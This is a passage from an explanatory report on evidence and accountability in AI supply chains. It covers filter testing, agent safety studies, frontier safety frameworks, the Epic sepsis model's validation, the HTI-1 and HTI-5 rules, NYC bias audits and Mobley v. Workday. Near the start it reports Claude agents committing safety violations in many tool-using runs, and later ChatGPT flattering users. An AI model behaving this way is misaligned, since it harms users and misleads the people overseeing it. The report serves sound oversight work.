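and the second term can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In 100,000 requests, the model would produce 1,000 harmful outputs, with these possible results.

| How the filter copes with this model's harmful outputs | Number that get through | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
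| It catches all of them | 0 | 0% |
| It misses one in ten, as in its supplier's test | 100 | 0.1% |
| It misses all of them | 1,000 | 1% |

The bottom row could occur if the filter's supplier had tested it mostly on abusive language, while the model typically failed by politely recommending a dangerous dose of medicine. Both test reports would still be accurate. The upper limit of 1% assumes that the product's users make the same kinds of request as the developer's testers did, so the true figure could be higher if users make riskier ones.

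Only a test of the two parts together can show how often harm gets through, and the integrator is usually the first company to have both. The test need not be huge. If harm got through on 0.1% of requests, a random sample of 3,000 would contain at least one case about 95% of the time. Finding none would therefore be fair evidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, provided the requests resemble those of real users and someone can reliably recognise a harmful answer.

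Giving a model tools, such as the ability to send email, adds ways it can do harm. *SafetyDrift* (2026) reports 182 runs in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The agent committed a safety violation in 2% of system administration runs, 5% of debugging runs, 60% of data-handling runs and 100% of runs that involved research communications. Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, showed much the same pattern in 19 runs. This weakly suggests that the task and the tools mattered more than the model, but there were only about five Haiku runs per category and both models come from one developer. Sonnet's rates alone varied so much that a violation rate from one kind of work would be a poor guide to another.

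### Upstream choices that restrict the product

The integrator can test the whole product, but it may not be able to fix the faults it finds. Hopkins and colleagues, most of whom were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compare AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup, which cannot be separated again to find the faulty one. Similarly, a fine-tuned model cannot be separated into the developer's contribution and the integrator's. Different combinations of upstream models and data could have produced the same behaviour, so the integrator cannot identify the source from the behaviour alone.

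Those downstream also cannot see some interactions. For example, an integrator might buy a fine-tuning dataset that overlaps with the developer's original training data, which may make the model overconfident about the overlapping material. The integrator would not know to check for this because the overlap lies beyond its accountability horizon.

Besides their study of explanations, Hopkins and colleagues examined how a developer's design choices affect what an integrator can achieve later, using fairness as their example. They modelled fine-tuning as learning new weights, r, for features that the base model had already learned, and derived the following limits on the size of those weights:

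(εᵥ / εₚ) × A ≤ size of r ≤ ηᵥ × B

Here εₚ measures how strongly the developer's model still responds to one attribute, such as sex, after being trained to ignore it, and εᵥ measures the same for the integrator's product. The symbol ηᵥ is the integrator's own limit on how strongly its product may respond to a second attribute, such as age. A and B depend on the models and the kinds of fairness involved.

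A medical product may have to take sex into account because it affects the right dose. The integrator can restore the response to sex that the developer suppressed, which raises εᵥ. But a higher εᵥ raises the minimum size of the weights, while a strict limit on age lowers the maximum. The more thoroughly the developer suppressed the response to sex, the smaller εₚ is and the narrower the range between this minimum and maximum. The integrator may then have to accept less accuracy or a weaker limit on age.

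To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds in photographs where water birds appeared mostly against water. They treated the background as the sensitive attribute, because a fair classifier should identify the bird without relying on it. They trained base models under three definitions of fairness, enforcing each with varying strength, and then fine-tuned them under separate constraints. For each base model, they plotted the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that fine-tuning could reach.

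The stronger the constraint on the base model, the worse the combinations available downstream. The developer's choice of fairness definition also affected the outcome more than the integrator's did. Hopkins and colleagues stress that this is no argument against making base models fair, since any upstream design choice, including doing nothing about fairness, affects what happens downstream. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect for companies that can retrain a whole model, because the researchers fine-tuned only the last layer of each network. It also used bird photographs, so the results may not carry over to tasks such as assessing job applications. Still, it shows why a model card that says only that the developer trained for fairness gives an integrator too little information. The integrator needs to know which definition the developer used and how strongly it was enforced,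 and testing the model's outputs may not reveal either.

### Results without their assumptions

A supplier can make its evidence much easier to reuse by stating what has to be true for the evidence to hold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the non-profit SaferAI looked for such statements in the frameworks in which 12 AI companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over AI. They scored each framework against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median total score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%.

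Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for stating the assumptions behind their safeguards against loss of control. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%. It acknowledged that these safeguards rest on assumptions, such as how a model is inclined to behave, but did not say which assumptions applied to which safeguard. Seven companies also scored 10% or less for explaining how fine-tuning, added tools and similar changes could raise a model's capabilities after assessment. Microsoft, which was among the better scorers, promised to repeat its evaluations at least every six months to account for such changes.

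These scores need careful reading because Stelling and colleagues judged what companies had promised in their frameworks, and a company may do more in private or less than it promised. They deliberately chose a demanding standard, and Anthropic published a new version of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment. The criterion on assumptions covers only loss of control, so it does not measure how well the same companies document tests for bias or medical errors. Yet companies have unusually strong reasons to be explicit in these frameworks, since laws in the EU and California now refer to them, so if the frameworks leave out assumptions, integrators should not expect to find them in routine test reports.

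Suppose the developer of the hiring tool's model reports that irrelevant personal details changed the model's judgement of a CV in 2% of tests. The integrator cannot tell from that figure alone whether the result applies to its product, so it must either repeat the whole test or take the result on trust. Now suppose the developer also reports that it tested a particular version of the model on one-page English CVs, with no system prompt. The integrator can compare these conditions with its own. If the version and language match but the supermarket's applicants send longer CVs and the tool has an elaborate prompt, the integrator knows to test the effect of those differences. It also knows that the evidence lapses when the developer changes the version. Similarly, if a filter's supplier listed the models and types of harm in its test, an integrator could judge whether the 10% miss rate was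 likely to apply to its product.

### What only the developer can test

Even though test results easily lose their validity, developers should not leave testing to the companies that build the products, because only the developer can inspect the training. A customer of ChatGPT could have documented its flattery in April 2025, but could not have traced it to a new reward signal or removed it from the model. The developer therefore has to supply the evidence about what the training data contained and which behaviours were rewarded.

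Upstream testing also takes far less work in total. If 2,000 integrators use a model and a thorough safety test takes a month of work, the developer can do in one month what would take the integrators 2,000 months between them. Many small integrators would not do the test at all. In the fine-tuning studies, some base models kept their safety behaviour better than others, so it would be useful for a developer to fine-tune its own model on a few ordinary datasets before release and publish the results. Integrators would still have to test their own versions, but they could choose a base model that is more likely to keep its safety behaviour.

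When every product relies on the same test, an oversight in that test affects them all. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* observes that AI supply chains lack the modularity and spare capacity that help conventional supply chains isolate and correct failures. Integrators' own tests provide some of that protection, and can be much narrower than the developer's. An integrator mainly has to run the complete product on the requests it expects from its users, and repeat this whenever it fine-tunes the model, changes a prompt, filter or tool, or learns that the developer has released a new version.

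## A sepsis prediction model sold to American hospitals

A test result can mislead even if the model hasn't changed since the test, because the model may now be used on different patients. The Epic Sepsis Model, perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care, is a well-studied example. Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and doctors often struggle to recognise it as it develops. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 4% increase in mortality for each hour that treatment is delayed.

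Epic Systems sells electronic health records, the software in which hospitals keep notes, test results and orders. In 2018 it released a model that calculated a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert. The model came as part of the records system. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that 56% of American hospitals and health systems used that system. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

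Epic had trained the model on data from a small number of hospitals. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), Epic reported an AUROC of between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a patient with the condition a higher score than a patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic published this range in a document that only people at institutions with access could open.

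### The test at Michigan

External validation means testing a system on data from somewhere other than where it was developed. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) did this with the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a relevant diagnosis code, plus two signs of body-wide inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

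The AUROC was 0.63, well below Epic's range. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays (18%). It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709 (67%). The other 6,128 alerts were false, so only 12% were correct, and staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Even the correct alerts often came too late to be useful. Clinicians had acted promptly anyway in 660 of the 843 cases, and only the other 183 patients had not received timely antibiotics.

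Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. A model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do.

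The model's inputs included antibiotics, which made this worse. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards adds little. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study by Kamran and colleagues, in which the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

The supermarket with the hiring tool could not have inspected its supplier's model or formula. A hospital had much of what it needed to check the sepsis model, because its own records contained both the model's scores and the patients' later outcomes. It could count missed cases without Epic's formula. But hospitals had no duty to do so, and many lacked the staff.

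### Later studies and a new version

The original model also performed poorly outside Michigan. Patel and colleagues combined three studies of it, covering 11 sites and more than 900,000 hospital stays, and obtained an average AUROC of 0.65. They also checked other Epic models. The end-of-life index scored 0.76, compared with Epic's figure of 0.89, but the deterioration index, which predicts intensive care transfers and deaths, scored 0.79, close to Epic's 0.80. A supplier's figures can therefore be accurate at other hospitals, but a hospital could not have known in advance which of Epic's figures would be.

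In 2022 Epic released a second version of the sepsis model. It replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and worsening organ function, and it let hospitals retrain the model on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The study set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, so that the sites could be compared.

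| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients above that score who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site, and this time Epic's own range, 0.83 to 0.86, was reasonably accurate. But a hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught far fewer than 60% of cases if its patients resembled Michigan's. All four systems had retrained the model before using it, so the study did not test how well it works without retraining. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version, while 95 organisations, which together had 731 hospitals, were using the new one.

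Better prediction also does not guarantee better care. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that the model had improved outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts. However, the researchers identified patients from billing codes, and staff looking harder for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

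### Why results differ between hospitals

Some of the variation is arithmetic. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a model catches, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it correctly stays silent. At Michigan these were 33% and 83%. The share of alerts that are correct, known as the positive predictive value, also depends on prevalence, which is how common the condition is:

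positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose two hospitals each admit 10,000 patients and the model has Michigan's sensitivity and specificity at both.

| | 7% prevalence | 3.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 700 | 350 |
| Cases caught | 231 | about 116 |
| Cases missed | 469 | about 234 |
| False alerts | 1,581 | about 1,641 |
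| Correct alerts, as a share of all alerts | about 13% | about 7% |

Halving the prevalence nearly halves the share of alerts that are correct. Nurses at the second hospital must check about 15 patients to find one case, compared with about eight at the first. Staff at the second hospital therefore have more reason to start ignoring the model, even though the model and its two accuracy figures are the same at both.

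In practice, sensitivity and specificity change too, because hospitals treat different kinds of patients. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The original model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. Patel and colleagues' figures for these hospitals range from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. About 12% of patients had sepsis at the two hospitals where the model did worst, compared with 4% to 5% at the two where it did best.

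These effects work in opposite directions. When fewer patients have sepsis, a smaller share of alerts will be correct, but the model may rank patients more accurately because they are easier to tell apart. At MetroHealth, which had the lowest prevalence of the four systems, 20% of patients above the threshold had sepsis, compared with 13% at Michigan. A hospital therefore can't predict its own result by adjusting a published result for its own prevalence.

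The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version during 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England, without showing its scores to clinicians. They then evaluated the same predictions against three accepted definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Visits counted as sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
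| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality to Medicare | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A supplier could truthfully report any of these figures, but a buyer learns little from the number without the definition behind it. Integrators face the same problem when a model developer leaves out the conditions of a safety test.

Timing is another source of variation. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the new version's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. For this reason, Wong, Currey and colleagues had to exclude about 10% of sepsis patients at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The shares differ because hospitals vary in how quickly they can take and process blood. When AUROC is calculated over a whole stay, an alert also counts as correct even if sepsis develops days later. If only sepsis within 12 hours counts, a nurse would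 have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case, depending on the hospital.

### A federal rule on disclosure

The United States tried to use software certification to get some of the missing evidence to hospitals. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies health records systems. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals rely on certified software, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. In late 2023, ONC finalised a rule called HTI-1. From January 2025, developers that supplied a predictive tool as part of certified software had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, called source attributes.

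| Subject | What the developer had to disclose |
|---|---|
| Origin | Who developed the tool and who funded it |
| Purpose | Its output, intended patients and users, and uses for which it was unsuitable |
| Data | What data the developer trained and tested it on, and whether it used details such as patients' demographics |
| Performance | How anyone had validated it, including externally, and how well it did |
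| Risks | Its known risks and limits |
| Upkeep | How the developer would maintain, update and monitor it |

Developers had to give the software's users the information in plain language. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that they could display it directly or put it behind a link or menu. Developers also had to apply risk management to their predictive tools. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

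If the rule had existed in 2018, a hospital considering the sepsis model could have looked for the billing codes in the description of the training data and asked who had tested the model outside the three original sites. Either step might have led the hospital to test the model on its own patients. But the rule did not require a local test, and a hospital could not have learned from any disclosure by Epic how many of its own patients the model would miss.

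In December 2025 ONC proposed another rule, HTI-5, to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and abolish the source attributes for predictive tools, by then widely called the "model card" requirement. ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to the law firm Reed Smith. In a letter to ONC about the plan, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the model card to a nutrition label.

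ONC released the final version on 26 October 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule cuts 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34 and revises seven. The rule still ends the model card requirement. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), an essay on the final rule, says that the card's 31 attributes and the risk management requirement both end on 28 December 2026.

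ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of commenters on the model card opposed removing it. Some replied that its main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, rather than clinicians at the bedside.

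The reply is persuasive, because a document that gets few clicks during care may still have been useful to a purchasing committee months earlier. The reference to the FDA is also weaker than it sounds, since many of these tools fall outside the agency's review of medical devices. ONC's argument about cost is stronger, but its estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, so it does not show how much the model cards cost.

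After December a hospital can still ask for the same information, but it will have to do so in its contract. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes at purchase and with every update, and to record which alerts their staff override. A large health system may get these terms, but a small one that depends on a single records supplier has much less power to negotiate for information that it could get without negotiating under HTI-1.

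### Which hospitals can test for themselves

Hospitals are left to test a model locally, whether or not it comes with a model card. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyses a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from their records supplier. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% said they had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% said they had checked for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins, members of larger health systems and those that built their own models were more likely to test. These figures are self-reported, and a "yes" could mean anything from a brief check to a study like Michigan's.

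Besides lacking money, a small hospital may have too few patients to retrain or test the model. Epic recommends retraining the new sepsis model on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits, and Mass General Brigham used about 250,000. Even a simple test needs enough cases of sepsis. The Mass General Brigham study included two critical access hospitals, which are small and usually rural. In five and a half months they had 11,215 visits between them, but only 102 cases of sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition and 19 under Medicare's. If a model caught a third of 19 cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 55%, a range too wide to be much help in deciding whether to keep the alerts on.

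A small hospital could still count its alerts and how many led to treatment, which would at least show whether the workload was unmanageable. Patel and colleagues recommend running any such model silently first, then paying for a full local study and continued monitoring. Many more hospitals could manage the silent run than the full study.

### Shared laboratories and a voluntary model card

In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed pooling the work in a network of public and private laboratories that would test models for everyone. Several of them were leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospital systems and technology companies, and two were federal officials. A laboratory with records from many hospitals could find weaknesses that a small hospital has too few patients to detect,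 and developers would not have to repeat the same test for every customer.

Republican members of Congress objected that such laboratories might have conflicts of interest. Large hospital systems and technology companies develop health AI themselves, so a network they ran could judge products from smaller competitors. Public funding, and rules that bar a laboratory from testing its members' rivals, would reduce this risk but would also exclude some of the institutions with the best data.

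The sepsis results also support a scientific objection to central testing, which is that it can screen out a bad model but cannot establish where a particular hospital should set its alerts. A laboratory that tested the new model on pooled records might have reported an AUROC of about 0.87 and recommended a single threshold, but neither would have been right for both Michigan and MetroHealth.

The study by Wong, Currey and colleagues suggests a compromise. The four health systems agreed on a definition of sepsis and a method, ran the analysis separately on their own records, and pooled only the results, so no patient data left any site. A laboratory could write the test and analyse the results, while each hospital ran it on its own records. Small hospitals with similar patients could combine their counts. They would still need someone able to extract the data, and public money would probably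 help most there.

CHAI has also developed its own model card and published a draft in 2024. Developers fill in a standard form on a tool's purpose, training data, performance and limits, much as HTI-1 required. Hospitals can attach this ready-made list to a contract, which will matter more once the federal requirement ends. But the card is voluntary, and the developer supplies the answers. In 2018 Epic could have honestly reported its range of 0.76 to 0.83 on such a card, and a hospital would still have had to compare the model's scores with its own patients' records to discover the missed cases.

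## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

American hospitals can decide whether to test a purchased model on their own patients, but employers in New York City cannot use certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The city's Local Law 144 has imposed this requirement since July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

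The duty falls on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool, although the vendor usually runs the system and holds much of the data. A lawsuit in California, Mobley v. Workday, is testing whether rejected applicants can hold the vendor liable.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give candidates for a job or promotion a simple output, such as a score or ranking. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which wrote the detailed rules and enforces them, defined this phrase narrowly. An employer comes under the law only if it does one of three things:

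- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Two employers in the same city can therefore use the same product, and only one may need an audit. The supermarket with the hiring tool could fall outside the law by giving an applicant's experience as much weight as the tool's score.

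A covered employer must commission an audit every year and publish a summary on its website. It must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool, as Langley explains in *NYC Local Law 144* (2026). Candidates have no general right to ask for a human reviewer instead. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, so an employer that publishes an audit showing severe bias can keep using the tool, subject to other laws against discrimination.

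The department's guidance states that the vendor "is not responsible for a bias audit of the tool". *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mainly to the limits of a city's powers, since few vendors are likely to be based in New York. Employment law also tends to focus on decisions such as hiring and firing, which employers usually make. Some vendors commission audits voluntarily.

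### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. American regulators have long used the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 does not mention this rule.

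If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss a disparity at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the ratio is 0.33.

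### How pooled data can hide a result

A single employer may have too few applicants for a useful test. If an employer selects three of ten people from one group and five of ten from another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.60, but chance could easily explain the difference. The city's rules therefore let auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool. If there are still too few real records, auditors can use test data instead.

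Pooling solves the problem of small numbers but can conceal what happens at one employer. Suppose two employers use the same tool.

| | Selected from group X | Selected from group Y | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.60, for X |
| Employer B | 480 of 900 (53%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 0.94, for Y |
| Pooled | 510 of 1,000 (51%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.98, for Y |

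Employer A's ratio is well below 0.8, and with 100 applicants in each group, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But employer A contributes only a tenth of the records, so it barely affects the total. The pooled figures reverse the direction of the disparity, so someone from group X who read the audit before applying to employer A would conclude that the tool slightly favoured their group.

Accounts of the pooling rule differ. Wright and colleagues and Groves and colleagues both say pooling is allowed only if the employer adds its own data. Gerchick and colleagues say an employer could rely on an audit that includes little or none of its own data. The difference may concern employers that have just bought a tool and have no records to add. Even under the stricter account, employer A's 200 records out of 2,000 would apparently be enough.

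Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. They often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses. The pooling rule may well permit this, but applicants cannot use shared results to tell how these employers differ.

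Test data caused other problems, though only 16% of the reports used it. Some audits used randomly generated applicant scores, which show nothing about how a tool treats real people.

A more common weakness was missing information about applicants, many of whom do not state their race or sex. Some applicants' details were missing in 83% of the audits. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the range in which each group's true selection rate could lie:

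s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Here n is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, s is how many of them the tool selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to the group, the lower limit applies when the tool rejected them all and the upper limit when it selected them all. Suppose the tool selected 45 of 100 women and half of the men, and another 40 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio for women would be 0.90, but the true figure could be from 0.64 to 1.21 if the men's rate stayed the same.

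On this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. That is an extreme case because it assumes that the unknown applicants all belong to one group, which is unlikely. If they have the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share falls to 28%. Even then, a published ratio of 0.85 or 0.90 is weak evidence that a tool is fair.

### Why a missing audit did not prove a breach

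In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers and spend up to 30 minutes per employer searching for audits and notices from 391 employers. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits and 12 notices.

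From these numbers, it seems that many employers ignored the law, but the researchers could not show that any particular employer had broken it. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, or might give its output too little weight to come under the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have received a bad result and decided not to publish it. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the absence of a published audit is a breach, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in the city.

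Most employers in the sample recruit Cornell graduates, so the sample may not represent shops or warehouses. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result. Fines for one violation, at $1,500 a day, come to $547,500 a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff win a discrimination case worth more than that. No federal rule protects an employer that publishes honestly. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may be why only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues analysed were below 0.8. Some employers do publish unfavourable figures. In the later and larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are not directly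 comparable because each audit contains many ratios.

### Getting data from vendors

An auditor needs the score and demographic groups of each person the tool assessed. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts, who said the calculation was simple but the data were hard to obtain. The employer has the duty to publish, so it and its auditor must persuade the vendor to cooperate. One auditor called the vendor the only adversarial party in the process and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Two others said non-disclosure agreements between vendors and their customers had blocked access. Some auditors could use only a restricted database or interface.

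*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows of data that gave excellent results. Others described auditors guessing people's race or sex from their names, although the rules forbid this. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split.

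Vendors have legitimate reasons to be cautious about what they share, since their records contain personal details of applicants to many companies and their models are trade secrets. But an impact ratio requires only outcomes by group, which a vendor could supply for one employer without revealing how the model works or identifying other employers' applicants. A fuller audit that tried to find the cause of a disparity would need much more access.

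Employers may also be an obstacle. Some clients collected no data on race or sex because it was sensitive, and then argued that their tools could not be biased. Others gave auditors full access only after early results suggested a problem.

### The Comptroller's review

The department relied on complaints to enforce the law, but rejected applicants rarely know whether a tool scored them, let alone whether the law covered it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), while the department had found one.

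The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). It made 13 recommendations, most of which the department agreed to adopt, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The 17 instances are potential breaches, but the gap between 17 and one suggests that the department's own checks were missing problems. Even with better checks, employers could still move outside the law's scope by changing how much weight they give a score.

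### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Chang (2026) explains and defends the legal theory in *Algorithm as Agent*. The main federal laws against job discrimination define an employer to include "any agent" of that employer. Mobley argues that if companies delegate part of their hiring to Workday, Workday is their agent and is itself liable. The surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

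Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in Northern California, has made several rulings.

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Dismissed the first complaint but let Mobley amend it |
| July 2024 | Dismissed claims of intentional discrimination, but allowed disparate-impact claims against Workday as an agent |
| May 2025 | Gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on age discrimination |
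| July 2025 | Extended the collective action to features of HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired in 2024 |
| June 2026 | Refused to dismiss key claims under disability law and California law |

The American law firm Seyfarth notes that the July 2024 ruling also rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency". On the separate theory that Workday acted as employers' agent, Lin distinguished between software that carries out an employer's instructions and software that takes part in the decision. If an employer used a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable. Mobley, however, alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating a decision to software from delegating it to a person.

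The collective action could be very large, since Workday disclosed that about 1.1 billion applications had passed through its software in the relevant period. Preliminary approval allowed possible members to be notified of the case, and they had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs (2026) in *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. The approval did not establish that Mobley's claims were true. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) objects that the court gave more weight to Mobley's allegations about the products than to Workday's evidence.

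In January 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had already reached that conclusion, as HR Dive reports. Lin disagreed, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately.

The June ruling went beyond age. According to FMG Law, it also let Mobley pursue the theory that the software may rely on signals such as employment gaps, which can be linked to disability or illness. The supermarket's tool, which marked down career breaks, had the same kind of flaw. Workday also argued that California's civil rights law did not apply, an argument Lin called "odd", Law360 reports in *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. The employers' association ASE warns that the ruling could subject a Californian vendor to Californian law for hiring anywhere in the country, and thinks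 an appeals court might reverse it.

By September 2026, no court had decided whether Workday's software discriminates or whether Workday acted as the employers' agent. Chang expects the case to reach summary judgment, where a judge can decide it without a trial, within the next few years. California has adopted the agent theory in its own rules. Since October 2025, they have defined an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a function that employers traditionally perform, even through an automated system.

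### A duty on the user or liability for the vendor

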